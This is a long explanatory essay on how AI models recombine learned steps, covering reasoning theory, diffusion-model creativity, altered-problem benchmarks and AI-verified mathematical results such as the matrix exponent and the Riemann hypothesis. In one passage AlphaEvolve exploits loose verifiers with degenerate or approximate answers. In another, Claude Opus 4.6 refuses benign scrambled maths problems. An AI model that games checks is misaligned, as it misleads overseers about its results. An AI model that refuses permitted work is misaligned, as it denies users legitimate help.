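The word table can also be drawn as a map, with a dot for each word and an arrow to each word that can follow it. This map has fifteen arrows, and every sentence the program can print is a route from the start marker to the end marker.

In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) apply the same picture to the written reasoning of language models. If the valid next tokens depend only on the last c tokens, each stretch of c tokens can be drawn as a dot, and each valid next token as an arrow to another dot. When c is 3, for example, the stretch "1 3 2" followed by "4" leads to "3 2 4". A piece of reasoning from question to answer is a route through this graph. They leave out loops, so every route ends.

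A model that has learned all the arrows can follow any route, including those that no example took. How many examples does it need to see? Let E be the set of arrows, so that |E| is their number, and call a route covered if each of its arrows appears in at least one example. Nadgir and colleagues prove that if the examples are routes drawn at random, all equally likely, the expected number needed to cover a fraction 1 − ε of all routes is at most

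|E|/ε

As long as more than a fraction ε of the routes is uncovered, each new example has a probability greater than ε of being an uncovered route, which contains at least one arrow that no earlier example used. The average wait for a new arrow is therefore less than 1/ε examples, and there are only |E| arrows to find.

For example, suppose a task has ten stages with ten possible states at each, and an arrow runs from every state to every state of the next stage. Each of the nine gaps between stages has 100 arrows, so there are 900 arrows in total, but there are 10^10, or ten billion, routes. Covering 95 per cent of the routes takes at most 900/0.05 = 18,000 random examples on average, which is fewer than two routes in every million. This bound is loose, and a little over 500 examples would usually be enough. If the examples were chosen carefully, 100 routes could show all 900 arrows, using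 one route for each ordered pair of states that alternates between the two.

The gap widens as the graph grows, because the number of routes can grow exponentially with vocabulary size while the number of arrows grows much more slowly. Nadgir and colleagues also prove that in some of these graphs short routes use every arrow, even though the longest routes are many times longer.

They tested the theory by training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on random routes through artificial graphs. In the most extreme case, the models saw about one in a hundred billion of the possible routes and learned more than 95 per cent of all the routes. A route counted as learned if the model gave it at least a tenth of the probability it would have if all routes were equally likely. This standard is lenient, but a model that had only memorised its examples would not meet it. The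 number of examples the models needed rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of arrows in the graph.

Another experiment found that the models had learned the visible steps in the routes but not the simpler system behind them. The researchers cut each route into blocks and replaced the symbols in each block according to a fixed code. With blocks of two and a code that turns 4 into 1 in the second block, 1324 becomes 1321. The underlying graph is the same, so a learner that worked out the codes would need no more examples than before. But the disguised routes have many more distinct arrows, and the number of examples the models needed rose to match.

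This matters for discovery because scientists often look for that kind of hidden system. But the result may not hold for every disguise or every network. When Finzi and colleagues trained networks on a cellular automaton, those with enough computing power probably did learn the underlying rule.

### Writing down where things stand

Ordinary reasoning sometimes depends on a long context, but a writer can lay it out so that each step needs only a short one. Someone who solves an equation and writes out the new equation after each operation needs only the last line to continue. Nadgir and colleagues used this idea to fine-tune a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. They trained each version of the model on 50,000 examples, with the solutions written in different ways.

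| What the training solutions contained | Accuracy on new equations |
|---|---|
| Each operation, with the current equation after it | 97.3% |
| The operations only | 58.7% |
| The answer only | 56.4% |

Listing the operations without the equations hardly helped. In about a sixth of that model's correct answers, the listed operations were wrong, so they can't have led it to the answer. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that this model was recognising patterns across the whole text, while the model that wrote out each equation was reasoning step by step. They regard these as two ends of a spectrum, because the same network can do either, or something in between, depending on how its training text is written.

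Reasoning step by step can make a model more vulnerable to mistakes, as the researchers found when they sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one. A random operation such as "add 5 to both sides" does no harm if the model then subtracts 5. When 30 per cent of operations were random, the model that wrote out every equation gave 190 correct answers, and the model that listed only operations gave 428. If a model relies on its last line, any mistake in that line carries over to the next. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, the step-by-step model tended to solve that one instead. They recommend writing down the state at moderate intervals to balance accuracy against fragility.

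The step-by-step model's accuracy also held up only to twelve operations, the length of the longest problems in its training examples, and then fell. The theory about short examples therefore helped less with a real language model than with the artificial graphs.

To test how much larger models rely on recent text, Nadgir and colleagues gave two Alibaba models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, access to only the question and a window of their latest tokens.

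| Test | Window at which Qwen3-14B kept 75% of its usual accuracy | The same for Qwen3-32B | Usual length of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 70 tokens | 40 tokens | over 992 tokens |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 400 tokens | 400 tokens | over 4,027 tokens |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 900 tokens | 600 tokens | over 6,054 tokens |

When Qwen3-14B saw the same number of earlier tokens picked at random, it kept only 0, 2 and 27 per cent of its usual accuracy on the three tests. So recent tokens matter most, and much of the reasoning is a chain of local steps.

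The theorem can't be the whole explanation, because it counts each exact context separately. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^350 contexts of 70 tokens, and no training text could include more than a tiny fraction of the transitions between them. The model has to treat many different contexts as the same situation, which is recognition by likeness. If that is right, the two ends of the spectrum work together in practice. Pattern recognition supplies each step, and writing the steps down lets the model combine them in orders it has never seen.

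### Why a perfect fit would only copy

A diffusion model turns random noise into images. During training, a program adds noise to an image, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide it completely, and the network learns to estimate the clean image. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves it slightly towards the network's estimate. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from the known puzzle that a network doing its training task perfectly would never produce a new image.

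The training set contains only a finite number of clean images, so the best possible estimate is an average of them, weighted by how likely each one is to be the source of the noisy image. Apart from a rescaling of the images, the estimate is

Σ wᵢ × (training image i), with wᵢ proportional to exp(−dᵢ²/2σ²)

where dᵢ is the distance between the noisy image and training image i, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

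Suppose each image is a single pixel, and the training set has one black image (0) and one white one (1). The pixel's current value is 0.6. If the variance σ² is 0.1, the white image has a weight of 0.73, so the estimate is 0.73 and the program makes the pixel lighter. Later, when the variance is down to 0.01, even a pixel still at 0.6 would give the white image a weight of 0.99995. Each move towards white increases the weight of white, which strengthens the next move, until the pixel is completely white. With thousands of full-sized images, the process also ends at one of the training images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) likewise argues that a diffusion model with a perfect training score would only memorise.

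Anything original must therefore come from whatever stops the network from fitting perfectly. Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which have two relevant restrictions. One is locality, which means that the network estimates each pixel from a small patch around it. The other is equivariance, which means that it does the same calculation everywhere in the image, so it doesn't know where a patch is. (The edges of the image give it some clue.)

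They then worked out the best possible estimate under these restrictions. The formula has the same form as before, but each pixel now has its own set of weights, and the weights apply to small patches from anywhere in the training images. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same surroundings, so they usually match the same part of the same training image, while distant pixels can match patches from different images. In the finished picture, each pixel has the colour at the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

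The simplest example uses patches of 3 × 3 pixels and two training images, one all black and one all white. The only requirement on a finished picture is that each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this requirement, because at least six of the nine pixels in any patch match the one in the centre. On a canvas 32 pixels wide, with the left edge joined to the right, the two training images allow nearly 4.9 million striped pictures, and stripes are only one kind of pattern that works.

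To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. They used four sets of small images, which showed handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and celebrity faces. The median r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was between 0.89 and 0.96 depending on the network and the images. This is unusually strong evidence for the theory, because the formula predicts individual new images and not just their average properties. The formula needs no training, but the researchers used trained networks to find out how the patch size shrinks as an image takes shape.

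The formula even predicts the networks' mistakes. Both sometimes produced trousers with three legs, because near the end of the process each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, which is too small to show how many legs the trousers already have.

The networks behind many image generators also use attention, which lets each part of an image draw on any other part. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their unchanged formula with one such network, the median r² fell to 0.77. A formula that only copies whole training images reached 0.48. The network often seemed to have turned the mosaic into a recognisable object. Patches therefore partly explain the images such a network produces, but not how the parts of an image come to make sense together.

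Researchers still disagree about the rest of the explanation. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends a similar theory from images to data made of separate symbols, and leaves attention for future work. Lukoianov and colleagues think locality comes from the statistics of the images, not from the design of the network. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same 1,000 celebrity photographs gave different results when details such as the number of channels or the treatment of the image's edges changed. It argues that neither locality nor the data is enough to explain what a model creates.

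In both the text and image cases, a model with a restricted view can't copy a whole example, so it joins pieces of different ones into new combinations. These combinations don't always make sense, as the three-legged trousers show.

### Altered problems

Researchers have many times changed the details of a familiar problem to test whether a model has learned general steps or memorised the solution. A small change should make the model fail if it memorised the solution, but not if it learned the steps. The results depend a lot on when researchers ran the test.

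Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models could do and changed a rule in each. One task was addition in base 9, where each column counts for nine times the column to its right. There, 27 + 15 is 43 instead of 42, because 7 + 5 is one nine and three left over. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, added two-digit numbers correctly every time in base 10 but only 23.4 per cent of the time in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16 (82.3 and 63 per cent), which programmers use and which probably appear more often in its training text. It mostly understood the instruction, since it gave the next number in base 9 correctly 90 per cent of the time.

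Memorisation alone may not explain that result. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step in base 9, it scored 38.6 per cent with no worked examples and 88.4 per cent with sixteen. The model could carry out the procedure, or learn it from the examples in the prompt, but often failed when given only an instruction. Wu and colleagues concluded that models have some abstract skill but also rely on narrow procedures that don't transfer.

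In the most cited test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), Apple researchers turned 100 school word problems from the GSM8K test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Scores fell for nearly all 25 models. Adding one clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65 per cent. The researchers concluded that language models are probably matching patterns, not reasoning formally.

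Part of that evidence has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models on the versions with new names and numbers. Only eight showed a change too large to be explained by chance. The new versions contained larger numbers, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of them. For two of the eight, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns. They did not retest the effect of irrelevant clauses, and all their models were small.

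Models that write out long reasoning before they answer did not solve the problem at first. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) subtly changed the conditions of simple problems, and the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini often fell by more than 60 per cent. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) altered a famous puzzle about breeding rabbits, whose numbers grow as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. It made the rabbits permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model interpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and gave the famous answer, while a model that answered without long reasoning got it right. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) and *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) also found sharp drops in scores on simplified puzzles.

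By 2026 the better models scored much higher on some of these tests. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave 1,000 pairs of problems from the Apple test to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. It solved 97.9 per cent of the originals and 96.6 per cent of the altered versions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) covers seven kinds of change to the same 100 starting problems. Distracting context made performance collapse in only one model, OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini.

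A harder test scrambles the text itself. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination in 13 ways, such as writing every second line backwards, and told the models how to undo each disguise. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 53 and 47 per cent for two smaller open-weight models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52 per cent, but mainly because it refused to answer. Its safety filters may have flagged the scrambled text as an attack.

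These results count against the claim that language models in general only match surface patterns, since the strongest models' performance hardly changed when the problems' surface details did. They don't show that these models no longer rely on memory, because the problems in the Apple test have been public since 2024 and newer models may have trained on them or similar ones.

In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43 per cent of a set of known riddles almost word for word. The models that recalled the most riddles were also the most accurate on them. The researchers take this as a sign of retrieval, but it may also mean that stronger models are better at both remembering and solving riddles.

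Reversing a problem gives a clearer sign of memorisation. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) hides one of the numbers in a problem, supplies the original answer and asks for the hidden number. "How many eggs are in three boxes of twelve?" would become "How many eggs are in each box if three boxes hold 36?" A model that answers "36" is probably remembering the old problem. The openly available models tested sometimes gave the original answer, although reversing the problems lowered some scores and raised others. Mixtral-8x7B fell from 57.4 to 42.9 per cent on GSM8K, while the newer Qwen3-32B went from 84.1 to 84.7.

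Changes that affect how the world works are probably still harder for models than changes of wording. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes a test of whether models can follow the consequences of an imagined change across many connected causes. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.11. All the models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the consequences follow more stable rules. Both models had familiar steps to work with, but it isn't obvious which steps apply to such open-ended questions.

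### Does a model only interpolate?

Sceptics sometimes say that models interpolate, or fill in the gaps between their examples, but can't extrapolate beyond them. If we measure only floor area and the training examples are houses of 50 to 200 square metres, a house of 120 is between them and one of 400 is not. With two measurements, we can draw the examples as points on paper and stretch a rubber band around them. Points inside the band are between the examples, and the enclosed region is called the convex hull.

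*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that this definition stops being useful when each example consists of many measurements. To be inside the hull, a new example must at least lie within the observed range of every measurement. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with 1,000 independent measurements each. The chance that a new example is neither the highest nor the lowest is 999/1,001 for any one measurement, and about 14 per cent for all 1,000. So at least 86 per cent of new examples fall outside the hull, even though they come from the same distribution as the training examples.

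For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to be inside the convex hull of the examples only if the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. That number grows quickly with d, reaching about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same effect in real images. They also tested whether new images were inside the hull when each image was represented by the internal numbers a trained network computes from it. When they used 10 of the network's 512 numbers, 92 per cent of test images from a set of small photographs were inside, but when they used 30, none were. They conclude that every successful model extrapolates in this sense, so whether a new case is inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will handle it well.

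*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) replied that images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, so the hull may be the wrong test. Suppose the training examples are the positions of the hour marks on a clock face. Their hull is a twelve-sided polygon. The point on the circle halfway between two marks is just outside the polygon, yet most people would say it lies between them. Balestriero and colleagues had already found that having data on a curve of this kind doesn't help new points fall inside the hull, which strengthens the case for a different definition of interpolation.

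I think both sides are partly right. The hull gives "between" a clear definition but doesn't capture what people mean by the word, and the everyday meaning isn't precise until someone says which differences matter. The claim that "models only interpolate" therefore can't be tested as it stands. A claim about which steps a model has learned is easier to test, because researchers can leave a step out of the training data and see what happens.

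### What recombination can reach

Suppose no training example in the task with ten stages goes from the fifth stage to the sixth. A model could learn all the other 800 arrows and still not complete any route. Recombination can produce any route made of learned steps, however long or unusual, but it can't supply a step the model never learned.

This limit is less severe than it sounds, for two reasons. First, a network can learn more steps than it has seen, because it treats similar situations alike. For example, it can subtract 10 from both sides of an equation it has never seen. Second, small steps can be combined to produce something new. A model that can spell can write any word, and a formal proof is a long chain of a few kinds of inference, so a theorem may be new even when every step towards it is familiar.

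In such cases the hard part is finding the right sequence of steps and following it without a mistake. If each step is correct 99 per cent of the time, a chain of 100 steps has only about a 37 per cent chance of being free of mistakes. An outside check on the result is therefore very useful, because the model can try many sequences and keep the one that works.

A step the model lacks has to come from somewhere else. Sometimes the user can provide it, as when sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's score on base-9 arithmetic. Training with feedback can strengthen a step that the model takes only rarely. Sometimes nobody knows the missing step yet, as with the mass of the Sun before Cavendish's experiment.

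## Results that AI systems have found and checked

Since 2023, AI systems have found new results mainly by trying many sequences of steps and keeping those that pass a test. A model proposes answers and a verifier tests them. The verifier can be any procedure outside the model, such as a proof checker, a program run or a laboratory experiment. These systems have now produced results on some of the most famous problems in mathematics, so there is no longer serious doubt that they can find new results. It is harder to establish how much of each result came from the model.

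### The generate-and-check loop

The first well-known case was FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. It worked on the cap set problem, and the card game Set contains a small version of this problem. Each card has four features with three possible values each, and three cards form a set if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection of cards that contains no set has 20 of the 81 cards. With eight features, there would be 6,561 cards. Nobody knows how large a collection without a set can be in that version, but the largest found before FunSearch had 496 cards.

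FunSearch looked for a larger one by repeating four steps:

1. A language model writes a short program that gives every card a score.
2. A fixed program, which people wrote, goes through the cards from the highest score to the lowest and keeps each card unless it would complete a set with two cards already kept.
3. A verifier confirms that the collection contains no set and counts the cards. It throws out programs that crash.
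4. The system stores the scoring programs that led to the largest collections, puts two of them into the model's next prompt and asks for a better one.

Suppose every card gets the same score and the fixed program takes the cards in numerical order, with the three values written as 0, 1 and 2. It then keeps exactly the 2^8, or 256, cards without a 2, because any card with a 2 completes a set with two earlier cards, one with its 2s replaced by 0s and the other with its 2s replaced by 1s. After about a million samples from the model, the best scoring program led to a collection of 512 cards. This is easy to check because any two cards determine the one card that would complete a set with them, so the verifier looks up one card for each of the 130,816 pairs.

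The model supplied most of what was new, since the fixed program finds only 256 cards without a good scoring rule. The verifier justified the result, so a reader can be sure of the 512 cards without trusting the language model. The truth of the result depends only on the rules of the game, which settle whether a collection contains a set. The fourth step passes the verifier's findings back to the model, so that later proposals start from the best earlier ones. People also contributed the problem, the fixed program and the idea of searching for scoring rules instead of collections.

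A search gives a faulty verifier many chances to make mistakes. Suppose one proposal in a million is right and the verifier mistakenly passes one wrong proposal in a thousand. It will pass about a thousand wrong answers for every right one. A human or a second language model that judges whether a proof looks convincing may well make mistakes at that rate, whereas looking up 130,816 cards requires no judgement. The early successes probably came in mathematics and programming because exact tests in those fields take little computation.

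AlphaEvolve, the successor that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, runs the same loop with stronger models and can rewrite long programs instead of one short function. Novikov and colleagues (2025) tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems in *AlphaEvolve*. It matched the best known answer in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. One improvement was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including the mathematician Terence Tao, used the system on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They found that it was also very good at exploiting loose verifiers, for instance by submitting degenerate cases or approximate answers that the verifiers accepted.

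### The record of 2026

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve needed problems whose answers a program could score. By 2026 models could write general proofs, which were often checked in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. In August OpenAI published results on ten problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Lean FRO, which develops the language, lists two more results for September. Anthropic produced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped to establish that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart.

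On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Most also came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

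About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project blog. OpenAI withdrew three others the next day because of a sign error. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that all three were in algebraic geometry and had no Lean code. A sign error is a typical mistake for a system that writes fluent mathematics, since the faulty proof looks almost exactly like a correct one, but Lean would have rejected the incorrect line.

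A proof can be correct without using a new idea. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examined 38 of the 372 groups of manuscripts, chosen because their problems are prominent. Xie classified the main device in each proof as new, a new combination of known tools, incremental or unclear, where "new" means that a comparison with earlier work found no precedent. An AI system read the proofs and made the comparison, so the verdicts are provisional. One of the 38 got "incremental" as its main verdict, and the rest were judged to be new devices, new combinations or some of each.

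One of the new techniques came from the problem of colouring every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Seven colours are enough, and mathematicians had known since 2018 that four are not, because they had found a finite arrangement of more than 1,500 points that cannot be coloured with four. The model proved that five colours are not enough either, without using such an arrangement. It showed that if any colouring exists, however irregular, then a well-behaved one with the same number of colours also exists, and it ruled out well-behaved colourings with five. Xie found no earlier theorem like the first step.

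The proof about Thompson's group F connects two existing bodies of work, as did Swanson's suggestion of fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome. The group is an infinite collection of ways to stretch and squeeze a line segment, and mathematicians had wondered since 1979 whether there is a fair way to average over it. The model proved in five pages that there isn't, using a 1983 theorem about a different subject, maps that move every point of a ball by at least some fixed distance. Xie saw connections of this kind repeatedly in the release, but found no new foundational theory comparable to the great frameworks of modern geometry.

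### Multiplying matrices

The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices, or square tables of numbers, takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so repeating his method within each of the seven products makes the total grow only as about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

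Progress in lowering the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent towards 2 had become very slow. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives the last two records before OpenAI's work as 2.371339 and 2.371177. Researchers had also applied AlphaEvolve to the problem, in a 2026 paper that *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) cites. In late September, OpenAI's collection included a bound of 2.258, and a manuscript dated 2 October lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25.

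The model reached this result using polynomials, whose products take few multiplications to compute. To find (2 + 3t)(4 + 5t), the school method multiplies four pairs of numbers, but three are enough: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 5 = 15, and (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) = 45. The middle coefficient is 45 − 8 − 15 = 22, so the answer is 8 + 22t + 15t². In general, polynomials with a and b coefficients need only a + b − 1 multiplications. The difficulty is turning this into a saving for matrix multiplication.

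Pass's reworking of the proof shows the central trick most clearly. Let A, P₁, P₂, P₃ and P₄ be polynomials in z with two coefficients each, and suppose someone needs the four products AP₁, AP₂, AP₃ and AP₄. Three polynomial multiplications are enough. Multiply A by P₁ − zP₂, by P₂ − zP₃ and by P₃ − zP₄. Then multiply the second result by z and the third by z², which only shifts their coefficients, and add all three. Almost everything cancels, and the sum is

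AP₁ − z³AP₄

AP₁ has three coefficients, so its terms stop before z³ and both products can be read off the sum. Subtracting the first result from AP₁ gives zAP₂, and the last product, AP₃, follows in the same way.

This saves nothing by itself. The three encoded polynomials have three coefficients each, nine in total, while the original four had only eight. But when more products are combined in this way, a stretch of empty positions opens up between the end of the first product and the start of the last. OpenAI's model had found a way to squeeze part of a further product into such a gap. In Pass's generalisation, c multiplications yield c + 2 products, one of them partial, and repeating the trick in many variables gives exponents as close as anyone likes to

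(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The lower logarithm measures the gain in products and the upper one the cost of longer polynomials.

| c | Exponent that the method approaches |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

The method is no better than the school method when c = 2, but it beats every record from before September 2026 when c = 10. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 9/4. These methods will not speed up real computers, because they help only with matrices too large to use in practice.

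OpenAI's proof established the bound without giving an algorithm. It used a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s for comparing multiplication problems, and people did much of the work of explaining the proof. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) extended the bound from the complex numbers to every number system in which division works. They also proved that the ingredients of the argument cannot give a bound below 9/4, but left open whether another method could.

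On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method of multiplying matrices has an exponent below 9/4, so ω is exactly 9/4. Maier describes the 111-page argument as a long detour. Repeatedly applying a faster method would shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows. The result also gives a bound for matrices of any given size. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which for 65,536 rows is eight times the number of entries in the answer. The Lean proof establishes the exponent for methods without division. This covers the main point, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems.

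Specialists have focused mostly on the October proof. Amanov and colleagues write that it uses "new ideas". Pass calls it a breakthrough and has built a theory of polynomial packings from one of its lemmas. Xie classifies the main argument as new but traces its ingredients to earlier work, including Strassen's theory and a 2026 paper by Alman and Li that the manuscript follows without citing. The model probably assembled a new method from mostly known parts and stated the result in the field's existing terms.

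The answer also counts against Felin and Holweg's view that a model treats as true whatever its training text says most often, because much of that text must have described 2 as the likely value of ω.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits the error in a formula that estimates such counts. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate for a trillion is off by at most about 1.1 million, or 0.003%. The hypothesis is that, apart from some trivial cases, every point where the zeta function, which encodes the primes, equals zero lies on the vertical line at 1/2 on the horizontal axis. One of the October manuscripts had already shown that no such point lies to the right of 7/8.

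On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released a four-page note and the proof, which exists only as Lean code (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026). The code is probably longer than all the Lean that people have ever written, according to Williams in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

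Alpöge says that he began in a simpler setting and steered the work towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas, so the choice of direction was at least partly his. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). No published account yet makes clear how many other directions the two tried, or how much of the argument Claude could have found without him.

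The Lean community took a day to check the proof. Its blog post *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the reasoning under four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier.

- **Is the statement right?** This matters because Lean checks only what someone has written. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless statement can differ from what its writer had in mind. But the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. Alpöge could not have adjusted it to fit his proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.
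- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people built the library, which has 175,187 modules, and got the same output.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own checker and several others, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that the usual axioms of set theory are sound.

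The testers ran the last check on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute code, in case the original contained something malicious. The proof could now be wrong only through a very unlikely coincidence.

Specialists can say much less about the proof's ideas. In its statement, the community refers to "the new ideas in this proof" and hopes that mathematicians will explain them. KIberblick remarked that nobody had yet understood the proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version but gave up on it as an "unreadable travesty of slop" after it had passed 250,000 pages. Nobody will know whether the proof combines known techniques or contains something deeper until people have worked through it. Some have started, and the Cambridge number theorist Jack Thorne has lectured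 on it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### A laboratory as the verifier

A proof checker needs nothing from the outside world, which is the main reason mathematics has moved much faster than other fields. In biology, results usually have to be checked by experiment. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design new proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in this way. Designing such a protein means choosing a chain of amino acids that will fold into the right shape. There are 20 amino acids to choose from, so there are 20^80, or about 10^104, possible chains of length 80.

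The models reasoned about the targets and wrote code, while specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests showed signs of binding for all five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026), which summarises a news story in *Nature*.

A success rate of 11 per cent is useful because laboratory tests can identify the designs that work. If designs succeed independently at that rate, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, achieved a higher rate of 19 per cent on five targets in 2023, though the targets and the standard for binding may not be comparable. The new finding is that a general-purpose model could do much of the work.

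Unlike a proof check, the experiment adds a new fact about the world. Nobody has recorded whether a new chain sticks to a certain protein, so the answer can't be in the training data. The laboratory test supplies it, just as Cavendish's lead balls supplied the fact missing from the records of the planets. Even the 89 per cent of chains that failed produced new observations that a later model could learn from, whereas a failed proof usually leaves only a suspicion that the problem is hard.

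The justification is also weaker, because a protein that sticks to everything can pass a laboratory test meant to find one that sticks to its target. A positive result therefore calls for further tests. Attaching to a target is only an early step towards a medicine.

### Success by trying everything

When OpenAI published its ten results in August, the programmer Simon Willison objected that the company had given the cost of its successes, about $2,000 in tokens, but not the number of problems on which it had spent as much and failed (Willison, 2026). Anyone who tries enough problems will solve some of them, so a list of successes alone is weak evidence of skill.

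In some sciences, a large number of failed attempts can cast doubt on the successes. If a company tests 4,000 useless drugs and accepts any effect that chance would produce one time in twenty, about 200 of them will seem to work. A proof, however, remains valid even if the same system failed on 3,600 other problems. When the verifier is exact, the number of attempts does not affect whether a result is knowledge, but it matters a great deal for judging how capable the system is.

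The October release did give the number, and about 9 per cent is a remarkable rate for open research problems. Little of the work was blind search, since a few hours of computing per problem were often enough. The search must have been narrowed almost entirely by patterns learned from earlier mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence than any percentage against the suspicion that the models had solved only famous problems that happened to suit them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that it was the problem people had most often named in advance as the one to watch. He adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

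### Whose ideas?

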